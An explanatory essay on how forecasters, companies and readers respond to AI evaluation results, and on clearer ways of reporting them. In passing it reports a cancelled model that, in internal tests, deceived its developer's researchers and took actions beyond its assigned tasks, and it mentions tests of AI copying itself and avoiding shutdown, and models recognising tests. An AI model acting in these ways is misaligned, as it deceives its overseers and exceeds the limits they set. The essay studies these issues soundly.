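In August 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group that the Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks to predict AI progress. Todd forecast that the best score on the math benchmark FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026. It was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, Todd expected 23% by the end of 2026, but a model reached 53% a year before that. Most of the panel expected even less progress than Todd did.

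The forecast would still have been wrong if Epoch AI had not corrected 42% of FrontierMath's problems in the meantime. Even if models had solved none of the faulty problems, a score of 94% on the other 58% would have given them about 55% on the whole test.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters were right that AI wouldn't have large effects on employment or economic output by now.

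Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that its experts expected faster progress, with a median 60% chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040. Todd notes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

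Todd had read the published scores but still made forecasts that were too low. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell from the scores whether the faster pace would last. Todd often picked a number halfway between the slower and faster trends, but the faster one continued. Todd also misread the scale, treating a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step when it can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. A few more months of results corrected both mistakes, and Todd's later forecasts were more accurate.

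Other forecasters did well over a shorter period. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The same forecasters were about 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a hacking benchmark. One published score seems to have helped a lot with FrontierMath. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* compares forecasts from before and after OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%. Before the announcement, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was below 24%, so o3 beat it a year early. Forecasts made after the announcement were much higher. Some of the difference could come from different people answering, but the announcement probably had some effect too.

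These records measure accuracy, but not how unsure each forecaster was, how much forecasters disagreed, or how many questions they thought were still open.

### What one new result does to a forecast

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts include a range, so they also show how uncertain one person was about one question. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of it being under 15 hours and a 20% chance of it being over 40. Seven weeks later, Cotra raised the guess to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

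The new evidence was METR's test of Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra gave more weight to the results for individual tasks than to the noisy 12-hour estimate. METR's set had 19 software tasks that would probably take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. It seemed implausible to her that models would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress.

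Cotra may have overcorrected. By 20 November METR had measured horizons of up to 27 hours. At the current pace, the figure would be about 35 hours at the end of December, which is inside the January range and well below 100. However, METR used new and harder tasks, so we can't compare the numbers directly.

Cotra gave no range in March, so we can't tell whether the new guess was more or less certain. The result also raised the question of whether a time horizon still means much for work that takes weeks. People usually split a month-long software project into pieces and share them out, so a model that can reliably do the pieces might be able to do projects of almost any length.

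The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts several times in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave METR's measurements as a main reason for expecting coding to be automated sooner. Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) barely changed their dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* but felt "somewhat more confident" because they had better evidence and more ways of making the forecast. Most people hope published results will reduce uncertainty in this way.

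Their confidence didn't last long. In November METR published its assessment of Anthropic and estimated from it that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. Even the boldest version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by then. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, and they name METR's report as the biggest reason. METR's estimate was rough, so it doesn't prove that the August model was wrong. But a forecaster who gets a result like this less than three months after becoming more confident should suspect that the extra confidence was a mistake.

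METR's report probably also left the group less sure about at least one question, whether AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They now put the chance at between 35% and 65%, depending on the forecaster, which is close to maximum uncertainty. In August the most bullish of them gave a 50% chance to an easier milestone with a deadline one year later, so they must all have thought this one unlikely then.

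Other readers of the same report drew weaker conclusions. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, became much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the forecasters were moving in the right direction but that some were overreacting. He also asked why they had needed METR at all, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid internal progress for months. A decent answer is that the companies benefit from appearing to make fast progress, so the same claim is more credible from an outsider who has seen the data.

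### Do test results bring opposing camps together?

Murphy and colleagues separated how unsure each expert was from how much the experts disagreed. If we pool everyone's forecasts into one distribution, its variance has two parts:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of their central estimates

The panel's experts disagreed a lot with each other, and each was also very unsure of their own estimates. Disagreement and individual uncertainty each accounted for roughly half the variation across all questions. If a new result brought every expert to the same central estimate without making any of them surer of it, the disagreement would disappear, but about half of the total variation would remain.

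In practice, the disagreement is hard to resolve. In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were very worried that AI would cause human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilisation by 2100, and 11 who were sceptical. Over eight weeks of reading, arguing and forecasting, the typical sceptic put in 80 hours and the typical worried participant 31. According to *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the worried group's median estimate of the risk fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them put this down to the growing attention AI was getting from politicians and the public, which was unrelated to the project.

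Participants could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. They looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. By the participants' own estimates, learning the answer would on average shrink the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

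The sceptics said that real demonstrations of danger were what would persuade them, so safety tests may matter more than the small average suggests. The average is small partly because the sceptics' initial estimates were so low. In the institute's example, a sceptic's estimate would rise from 1% to 3.4% if a question came out the worrying way. That rise would more than triple the estimate but close only about a tenth of a gap that size.

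Forecasters seem to converge more easily on narrower questions. METR (2025) worked with the institute on a pilot survey of eight people with experience in AI or in forecasting it, and ten superforecasters. Participants estimated the chance that AI progress would become at least three times as fast before 2029. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups then estimated it again, supposing that tests had shown AI beating human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians became 20.5% and 18%, so the gap shrank from 12 points to 2.5.

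The imagined result brought the two groups closer together because it made the superforecasters less sure. Someone who moves from 8% to 18% goes from 0.40 bits of uncertainty to 0.68.

Not every result would have had this effect. Both groups said that a superhuman score on RE-Bench, a set of day-long AI research tasks, would tell them little because many of them already expected it. Results about the speed of AI progress also could not settle what that progress would lead to. The experts gave a median chance of over 18% to each of four extreme outcomes for society, while the superforecasters gave less than 0.5%, and the gap remained even when everyone assumed a tenfold acceleration. The survey can only be suggestive because it asked just 18 people to imagine results.

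People may also misjudge how they would react to a result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%. They said this would rise to 1.5% if an AI model matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most thought no model would do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025.

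If experts in general reacted as these experts predicted, their estimates of the risk should then have risen about fivefold. Later that year, the institute asked 77 other forecasters and experts about a similar but slightly broader kind of outbreak, and their median estimate was again 0.3%. The two surveys had different participants, and some of the second group may not have heard about o3's score. They may also have doubted that a written test is good evidence about laboratory work.

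The second survey was part of the best available study of how a real result changes minds. A non-profit called Active Site had given 153 novices eight weeks to try laboratory tasks involved in rebuilding a virus. A randomly chosen half could use AI models as well as the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group to complete all three main tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%.

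Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters learned the result and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 didn't change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change was reasonable because, judging by the percentages, there were only four successes in one group and five in the other, and the models were from summer 2025.

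Forecasts also fell within a much narrower range the second time. But the participants had seen each other's forecasts as well as the result, and people often move towards the middle when they learn what others think. To separate the two effects, the institute would have had to show some participants only the result.

Readers can't yet tell from track records whether to trust superforecasters or experts more. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and experts about several threats to humanity, including AI. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall.

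### What companies and governments do with the results

Withdrawing a model or adding a safeguard costs more than changing a forecast. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, looked for signs that companies act on outsiders' findings. It collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings about advanced models. Of these, 211 described a possible safety hazard in a particular model or at a particular company, and 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk.

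The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). A response counted only if the company documented a particular step, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and credited the finding. Governments didn't do much more. The researchers could trace some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

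Because the definition is strict, 86% is an upper limit on how often companies did nothing. A company may fix a problem without saying so, or announce a fix without crediting the person who found the problem. If companies quietly fixed half of the 154 problems, they would have dealt with 57% of the total. But people outside the company who learn from the evaluator that a model has a dangerous flaw can't find out whether it still does, so the published finding leaves them with another open question. The study didn't measure anyone's uncertainty directly.

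Companies sometimes act on their own test results even when this means cancelling a major release. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which summarises an article in *The Wall Street Journal*. The model was supposed to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help.

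OpenAI gave up a flagship product over these results, which is good evidence that alignment tests can affect decisions even though they are hard to interpret. A company can decide that a model is worse than the last one without knowing how often it will deceive people in real use. But the results were internal, so publication didn't cause this decision.

The public record is also biased. A model that does badly enough on its tests may never get a system card, so someone who reads every card will mostly see results that a developer considered good enough.

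### How ordinary readers respond to conflict and doubt

No published experiment seems to have measured how sure ordinary people were before and after seeing a system card or a table of benchmark scores. The closest evidence comes from studies of other topics.

In *Conflict Aversion* (1999), the psychologist Michael Smithson compared how people respond to sources that agree on something vague and sources that make precise but contradictory claims. For example, two AI evaluators might both report that a model can do between 30% and 70% of some kind of work, or one might report 30% and the other 70%. Although the range is the same in both cases, Smithson found that people generally preferred the vague agreement and thought sources who contradicted each other were less credible.

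This isn't necessarily irrational. Two evaluators who both say "30% to 70%" can both be right, but if one says 30% and the other says 70% about the same thing, at least one is wrong, and the reader doesn't know which. Smithson measured individuals' preferences and their trust in the sources, which are related to their uncertainty but aren't direct measures of it.

Professionals also react to disagreement among experts, though they don't always treat it as worse than vagueness. *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues, 2011) asked American insurers to set premiums for floods, hurricanes and house fires. The insurers charged more when experts gave a vague estimate of the risk than when they gave a precise one. For floods and hurricanes, they tended to charge even more when the experts contradicted each other. For fires, they charged less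 when the experts contradicted each other than when the estimate was vague.

News about food may be the closest everyday equivalent to a stream of contradictory AI results. *Adverse Outcomes Associated with Media Exposure to Contradictory Nutrition Messages* (Nagler, 2014) used a national survey of Americans and found that those who had come across more contradictory news about things like wine, fish and coffee were more confused about what to eat and more likely to think that nutrition scientists keep changing their minds. People with these beliefs were also more doubtful of advice that scientists hardly dispute, such as eating vegetables and exercising.

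A survey like this can't show whether contradictions cause confusion, since confused people may notice or remember more of them. Clark, Nagler and Niederdeppe (2019) addressed this by randomly choosing who would read contradictory headlines about carbohydrates and fats, and the headlines did increase confusion. Both studies asked people how confused they felt about food in general, not how unsure they were about a specific question, such as whether coffee is bad for the heart. A reader could rightly become less sure about coffee and still have no good reason to give up vegetables.

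If contradictions damage trust, a developer might worry that admitting uncertainty will too. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read a figure, such as one for unemployment or migration, with or without a statement that it was uncertain. Those who saw the statement judged the figure to be less certain. When the statement gave a numerical range, their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly. It fell more when the statement just said in words that the true figure could be higher or lower.

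Among the studies of ordinary readers, this one comes closest to measuring how unsure a person is about a particular figure. Its results suggest that developers would lose little public trust by printing margins of error beside their scores. But the participants read short passages about a single number, while a system card contains hundreds, and nobody knows whether readers would react the same way to a margin of error on every one.

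### What hospitals and restaurants did once their grades were public

Governments have published grades for hospitals and restaurants for decades, and economists have studied how the people receiving the grades behaved. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing each hospital's and surgeon's death rates for heart bypass surgery. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so that hospitals wouldn't look bad for taking difficult cases.

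Hannan, Kilburn and colleagues (1994) reported in *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* that the state's adjusted death rate fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992. But surgeons can improve their figures without getting better at surgery. Suppose a surgeon has 90 patients with a 2% risk of dying and 10 with a 20% risk. On average, 3.8% will die. If the surgeon turns away the ten sickest, the rate falls to 2%. Perfect risk adjustment would cancel this out, but a surgeon who examines a patient can see signs of danger that the state's formula doesn't include.

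*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) looked for this by comparing elderly heart patients in the two states with patients elsewhere, before and after the report cards. It included patients who didn't have surgery, who don't appear in the published death rates. It found that surgeons shifted towards healthier patients. The report cards also helped very ill patients get to the hospitals best able to treat them. On balance, though, care cost more and patients did worse, especially the sickest. The study covered only the first few years, so hospitals may have adapted better later.

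Few patients used the grades. Schneider and Epstein (1998), in *Use of Public Performance Reports*, surveyed 474 people who had undergone bypass surgery in Pennsylvania. Only 56 knew about the state's guide before their operation. Eleven said its grades had mattered at least moderately to their choice, and four of those could correctly state one of the grades. Hospitals and surgeons evidently cared about the grades much more than patients did. Likewise, AI developers may consider published scores when they train and choose models, even if few of their customers read them.

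Restaurant grades are far easier to read. In 1998 Los Angeles County began issuing cards marked A, B or C for restaurants to put in their windows. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that hygiene scores rose, customers began to favour restaurants with better grades, and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%. For years, this was a favourite example of how a simple disclosure can make an industry improve.

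Daniel Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, collected better data and found another explanation for the fall in illness. California's largest salmonella outbreak on record had struck the south of the state before Los Angeles introduced its grades, so illness was unusually high and would have fallen anyway. Other counties in southern California had a similar fall without changing how they graded restaurants.

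These studies of hospitals and restaurants measured what people did, not uncertainty in any sense. We can infer from restaurants' sales that some diners changed their minds about where it was safe to eat. The work by Ho and his colleagues doesn't undermine that finding or the rise in hygiene scores. But higher scores don't prove that kitchens became cleaner, since an inspector may hesitate to deduct the point that would lose a restaurant its A.

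## Which ways of reporting results make them clearer?

Readers of a system card get hundreds of numbers, rather than a single letter grade like a restaurant's, and often have to guess what the numbers imply. Most proposals for clearer reporting would have developers explain more about each number. That makes long documents longer, so each addition has to help readers work out something they otherwise couldn't.

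### Tying a result to a claim

Readers often think a result shows more than it does. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026), a biochemist who writes for the research centre CSET, recommends asking what the researchers measured and what claims that supports, as biologists do when they critique a new paper. Batalis gives the example of someone who can pick Vientiane as the capital of Laos from a list that also has London, Paris and Rome, but who might not be able to name it unprompted. Likewise, a model that finds errors planted in published laboratory protocols may not be able to help someone whose experiment has failed. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, adds the question of what evidence connects the test to the claim.

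Anyone can ask these questions, but readers can't answer them unless the developer explains what the test was for. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) advises people who build safety tests on how to design, run and report them. It explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built. Many readers would take the phrase to mean that the model will do less harm, which is a bigger claim.

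Anthropic also distinguishes requests for something harmful, such as instructions for self-harm, from innocent requests where a mistake would be dangerous, such as a question about a drug's dose. A model could handle one kind well and the other badly, so a single safety score could mislead people who care mostly about one of them.

In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, which accompanies a $5 million grant programme, Anthropic similarly advises researchers to define exactly what counts as a pass or a fail, and to count needless refusals as well as harmful answers. If only harmful answers counted, a model that refused every request would get a perfect score.

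Anthropic's August risk report sets out its argument about misalignment as eight numbered claims, followed by a list of limitations, so a critic can say which claim is wrong. But a clear claim can still be hard to test. The blogger nostalgebraist complained in *nostalgebraist's shortform* that the system card for Claude 4 might have looked much the same if the model had been deceptive. If so, reading the card, however long, shouldn't change anyone's estimate of how likely the model is to be deceptive.

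### STREAM and thresholds fixed in advance

A developer can partly answer this complaint by saying, before the test, which results would change its conclusion. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) includes this in a reporting standard for benchmarks of chemical and biological skills that could help someone build a weapon. The standard has 28 criteria, including how testers marked the answers and how well human experts did. Developers can use it as a checklist, and outside reviewers can use it to score a report.

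In one of STREAM's invented examples, the developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill at fixing laboratory problems. A score of 60% or more would be only minor evidence that the model has the skill, and the developer would have to test further. Readers who saw only the 60% threshold might wrongly think that a score at or above it proved the model dangerous.

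The timing matters because a developer that sets the threshold after seeing the results can choose one that the model stays under. If the model scores 63%, a developer that had committed to a 60% limit would have to run more tests, but one that hadn't could set the limit at 65% and call the model safe.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the three reports included an example question from the benchmarks or specified what results would have overturned its conclusions. Anthropic published thresholds for individual benchmarks but didn't explain what combination of results would have led to a different overall conclusion. The reviewers chose these reports partly because they were unusually detailed, so other reports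 at the time were probably worse. The three reports date from spring 2025, and newer ones may be better.

McCaslin and colleagues think developers can meet many of the criteria in a few sentences. Thresholds are harder, because a company might commit to a limit that later turns out to be silly. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing thresholds that indicate greater risk but don't bind the company. The company could then revise them openly, but would still be embarrassed to move one without a good reason.

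### Error bars, settings and grades

Error bars, which a computer can calculate instantly, help readers avoid mistaking luck for a real lead. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the government department ISED Canada, recommends them for almost every evaluation. NIST, the US standards agency, has also tried a more elaborate statistical method on 22 models and three benchmarks. The method estimates how hard each question is, which could help testers spot questions that need checking.

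But an error bar doesn't show how the result would change under different settings. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to solve problems in laboratory work. The models had to choose one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later recommended a harder version in which models had to identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI's report therefore showed no progress between the two models, although there had been a fair amount. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have been saturated.

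Readers often can't check which settings an evaluation used. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting was missing, such as the temperature or the maximum length of an answer. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsider gave 16.6% of these settings on average and the developer gave none. The collection relies heavily on leaderboards and automatic conversion, so it may have missed settings that developers published elsewhere.

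Reuel and colleagues' remedy is a website that gathers the scattered results and flags what is missing. Researchers can use it to see which settings are absent or differ between two scores. Other readers see a plain summary of what the benchmark measures, its main caveat and whom it is meant for. Much of the work is automatic, so developers don't have to fill in another form. The US government is also working on common practices, but those in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* are voluntary.

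AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, gives chatbots a simple overall grade, from "Poor" to "Excellent" on a five-grade scale, for how well they resist prompts meant to draw out harmful answers (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILUMINATE*, 2025). Experts can also look up separate results for 12 kinds of hazard, such as privacy and violent crime. The technical report discusses how much scores and grades vary, and warns that the AI models marking the answers can be wrong.

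A five-grade scale hides most of the small leads that might be luck, but it can exaggerate the difference between two similar models that fall on opposite sides of a boundary. A model whose true performance was exactly on the boundary would get the higher grade about half the time, no matter how many prompts the testers used. Readers who see only the grade can't tell that the model was close to the boundary.

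### One result written in two ways

Suppose a developer tests whether its new AI agent, Model B, deletes files it should keep. The system card could simply say:

*Model B avoided harmful deletions 96% of the time, up from 90% for Model A.*

Or it could give a full statement:

| | |
|---|---|
| Claim | Model B deletes a file it should keep in fewer than 5% of ordinary office clean-up jobs. |
| Test | Engineers outside the company wrote 400 different jobs. A program checked which files were missing afterwards. |
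| Settings | Released version, default reasoning effort, one attempt per job, usual permission filter switched off. |
| Result and error | Model B failed 16 jobs (4%), with a 95% interval of 2.5% to 6.4%. Model A failed 40 of the same jobs. On 32 jobs, one model failed and the other didn't. |
| What would count against the claim | More than 20 failures, a limit the developer set before testing, or a failure rate above 5% in monthly checks of real jobs. |

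A reader can't tell from the bare score whether the model fails in 4% of jobs or 4% of deletions. The full statement shows that an office with 50 such jobs a week should expect about two to fail, or fewer if it leaves the permission filter on.

The reader can also see that the evidence for the claim is fairly weak. If Model B's true failure rate were exactly 5%, it would still do this well about one time in five. The improvement of 6 percentage points over Model A is much more certain. The developer reported how often the two models' results differed, so a reader can calculate that the margin of error is only 2.7 points.

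The last row is also useful after the release. If the monthly checks find a failure rate of 9%, readers will know that this counts against the claim by the developer's own standard. They still can't tell whether Model B recognised the test unless the developer reports that too.

The full statement takes about 100 words, so a system card with 200 results in this form would need about 20,000 words for the results alone. That is around two thirds of the length of an average system card today. Developers could reasonably use the full statement only for results that affect whether they release the model or which safeguards it needs.

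### Should readers see the evidence or only the verdict?

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are still too vague to verify, so companies and outside investigators should produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust that an evaluator like METR wasn't lying, but they wouldn't have to rely on its judgement about difficult scientific questions.

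Cotra expects this to help rival companies. Legal and social barriers make it hard for them to share safety methods privately, so they learn about one another's methods mostly from public documents. It would also let outside scientists help set safety standards, who would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have less to gain than company staff from moving fast.

Publishing the evidence would also let people judge the evaluators. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and an evaluator who clears 95% of safe models declares it safe. If the evaluator also clears 10% of dangerous models, the reader's estimate should fall to about 3%. If the evaluator is friendly to the company and clears 60% of dangerous models, the same verdict should lower the estimate only to about 14%. Most people wouldn't have to read the evidence themselves, because they would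 benefit if a few specialists read it and complained about bad evaluators.

There is still a good case for short verdicts. All the policy people Reuel and colleagues interviewed wanted clear takeaways, because they have little time to piece together technical details. Readers without technical training may also misread the evidence and end up further from the truth than if they had trusted a competent evaluator. A report can open with a verdict and then give the evidence, as AILuminate does, so readers have to do without the evidence only when it is secret.

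Some evidence will be withheld. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious people or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. To address this, the company wants to give METR staff the same kind of access as an employee and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Three weeks later, METR published its assessment of AI research at Anthropic, but the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Cotra, who works at METR, accepts that perfect transparency isn't possible. METR's own investigation of the attack on Hugging Face included an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code.

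STREAM lets developers show details that are too sensitive to publish to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then confirms publicly that it has seen them. ISED Canada similarly recommends different levels of detail for the public, trusted institutions and developers. It also recommends keeping methods of attacking a model out of public reports, since they could serve as instructions. These arrangements protect sensitive details, but the public has to trust whoever saw them.

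Access also doesn't guarantee that anyone will learn much. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure companies' promises of access lead to useful results. For example, in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from the company's internal version of its August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers could check Anthropic's reasoning, but they couldn't compare its account with the underlying records. An evaluator who has used their access to run a new test or search the original transcripts deserves more weight.

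### Training to the test, rituals and lost readers

If everyone reports the same tests, developers have a stronger reason to train their models to do well on them. In *AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser et al. (2026) connect this to the economist Charles Goodhart's insight that people start to pursue a measure instead of what it was supposed to track. They think this problem is especially hard to avoid with AI, partly because models can recognise a test and work out its purpose.

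Testers can share the method while keeping the questions secret. AILuminate has practice prompts for developers and hidden ones for the benchmark. Defense One (2026) describes AITE, a voluntary NIST programme that provides common scoring rules and test data developers haven't seen, starting with image analysis. ISED Canada suggests that benchmark makers publish some questions and hold back others. If a model scores 95% on the public questions and 80% on equally hard private ones, it was probably trained on the public ones or something very like them.

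However, secret questions make it harder for outsiders to find mistakes like those in FrontierMath. They also can't stop a model from recognising that it is being tested. The test's owner may have to see the model's answers, and the developer may have to trust the owner with an unreleased model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's pilot of double-blind evaluations, which take place in cryptographically secure environments. In principle, such a setup could let an outsider run private questions on a private model without either side seeing the other's secrets.

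Filling in standard forms can become routine, and ISED Canada warns that rigid forms may encourage gaming. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this in STREAM by replacing vague questions with specific ones. For example, a developer has to say whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, which is harder to answer with generalities. But STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for honestly describing a very bad test. The description would still be useful to readers who study it, but the marks alone would be misleading. Reuel and colleagues' site calculates how complete the documentation is but gives no grades, because they want to make gaps visible, not enforce a standard.

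Reporting standards also tend to lengthen reports. STREAM counts only information in the model report, so a developer can't get credit by pointing to the benchmark's original paper. Readers don't have to search through several documents, but they have a longer report to read. A short summary with links to the details would suit most people better, as long as the summary includes the important warnings.

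### Has any of this helped readers?

Reporting results separately for each group can reveal a weakness that an average might hide. In November 2026, OpenAI published a model card for software that detects images of child sexual abuse. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the software caught about 61.3% of such images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. If images tagged as showing Black children made up 15% of the total and the software caught 88% of the rest, the overall figure would be a respectable 84%.

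An organisation that knows about the gap can add human checks where the software is weak. But OpenAI exposed itself to criticism by publishing the gap, while the makers of rival software publish no such figures and may be doing worse. Rodriguez and colleagues think fear of criticism and liability is a major reason why companies don't publish their results.

Adding a comparison doesn't always make results clearer. Google reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six chemistry and biology tests without human experts' scores. When Reed and colleagues added those, the model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the others. But the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than the model had, which makes the model look better than it should. Reed and colleagues say so in a note under their chart, where many readers will miss it.

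These examples show that people can draw better conclusions from fuller reports, but not that they usually do. The best experimental evidence is for error bars. People in the BBC experiment and its companion experiments took a numerical range to mean that a figure was less certain, but trusted it only slightly less. No experiment seems to have measured whether the other practices help readers understand AI results better. Five people tried out a draft of STREAM, but the aim was to check whether they gave the same marks. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people, who were generally positive about Evaluation Cards, and one said it saved a huge amount of time. The researchers still plan to test systematically how well people can use it.

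A suitable experiment wouldn't be very difficult. Researchers could randomly give people either bare scores or full statements, then ask them to predict, with probabilities, how the same models would do on a new test. The predictions would show whether the full statements made people more accurate or only more hesitant. The researchers could also record how many people stopped reading.
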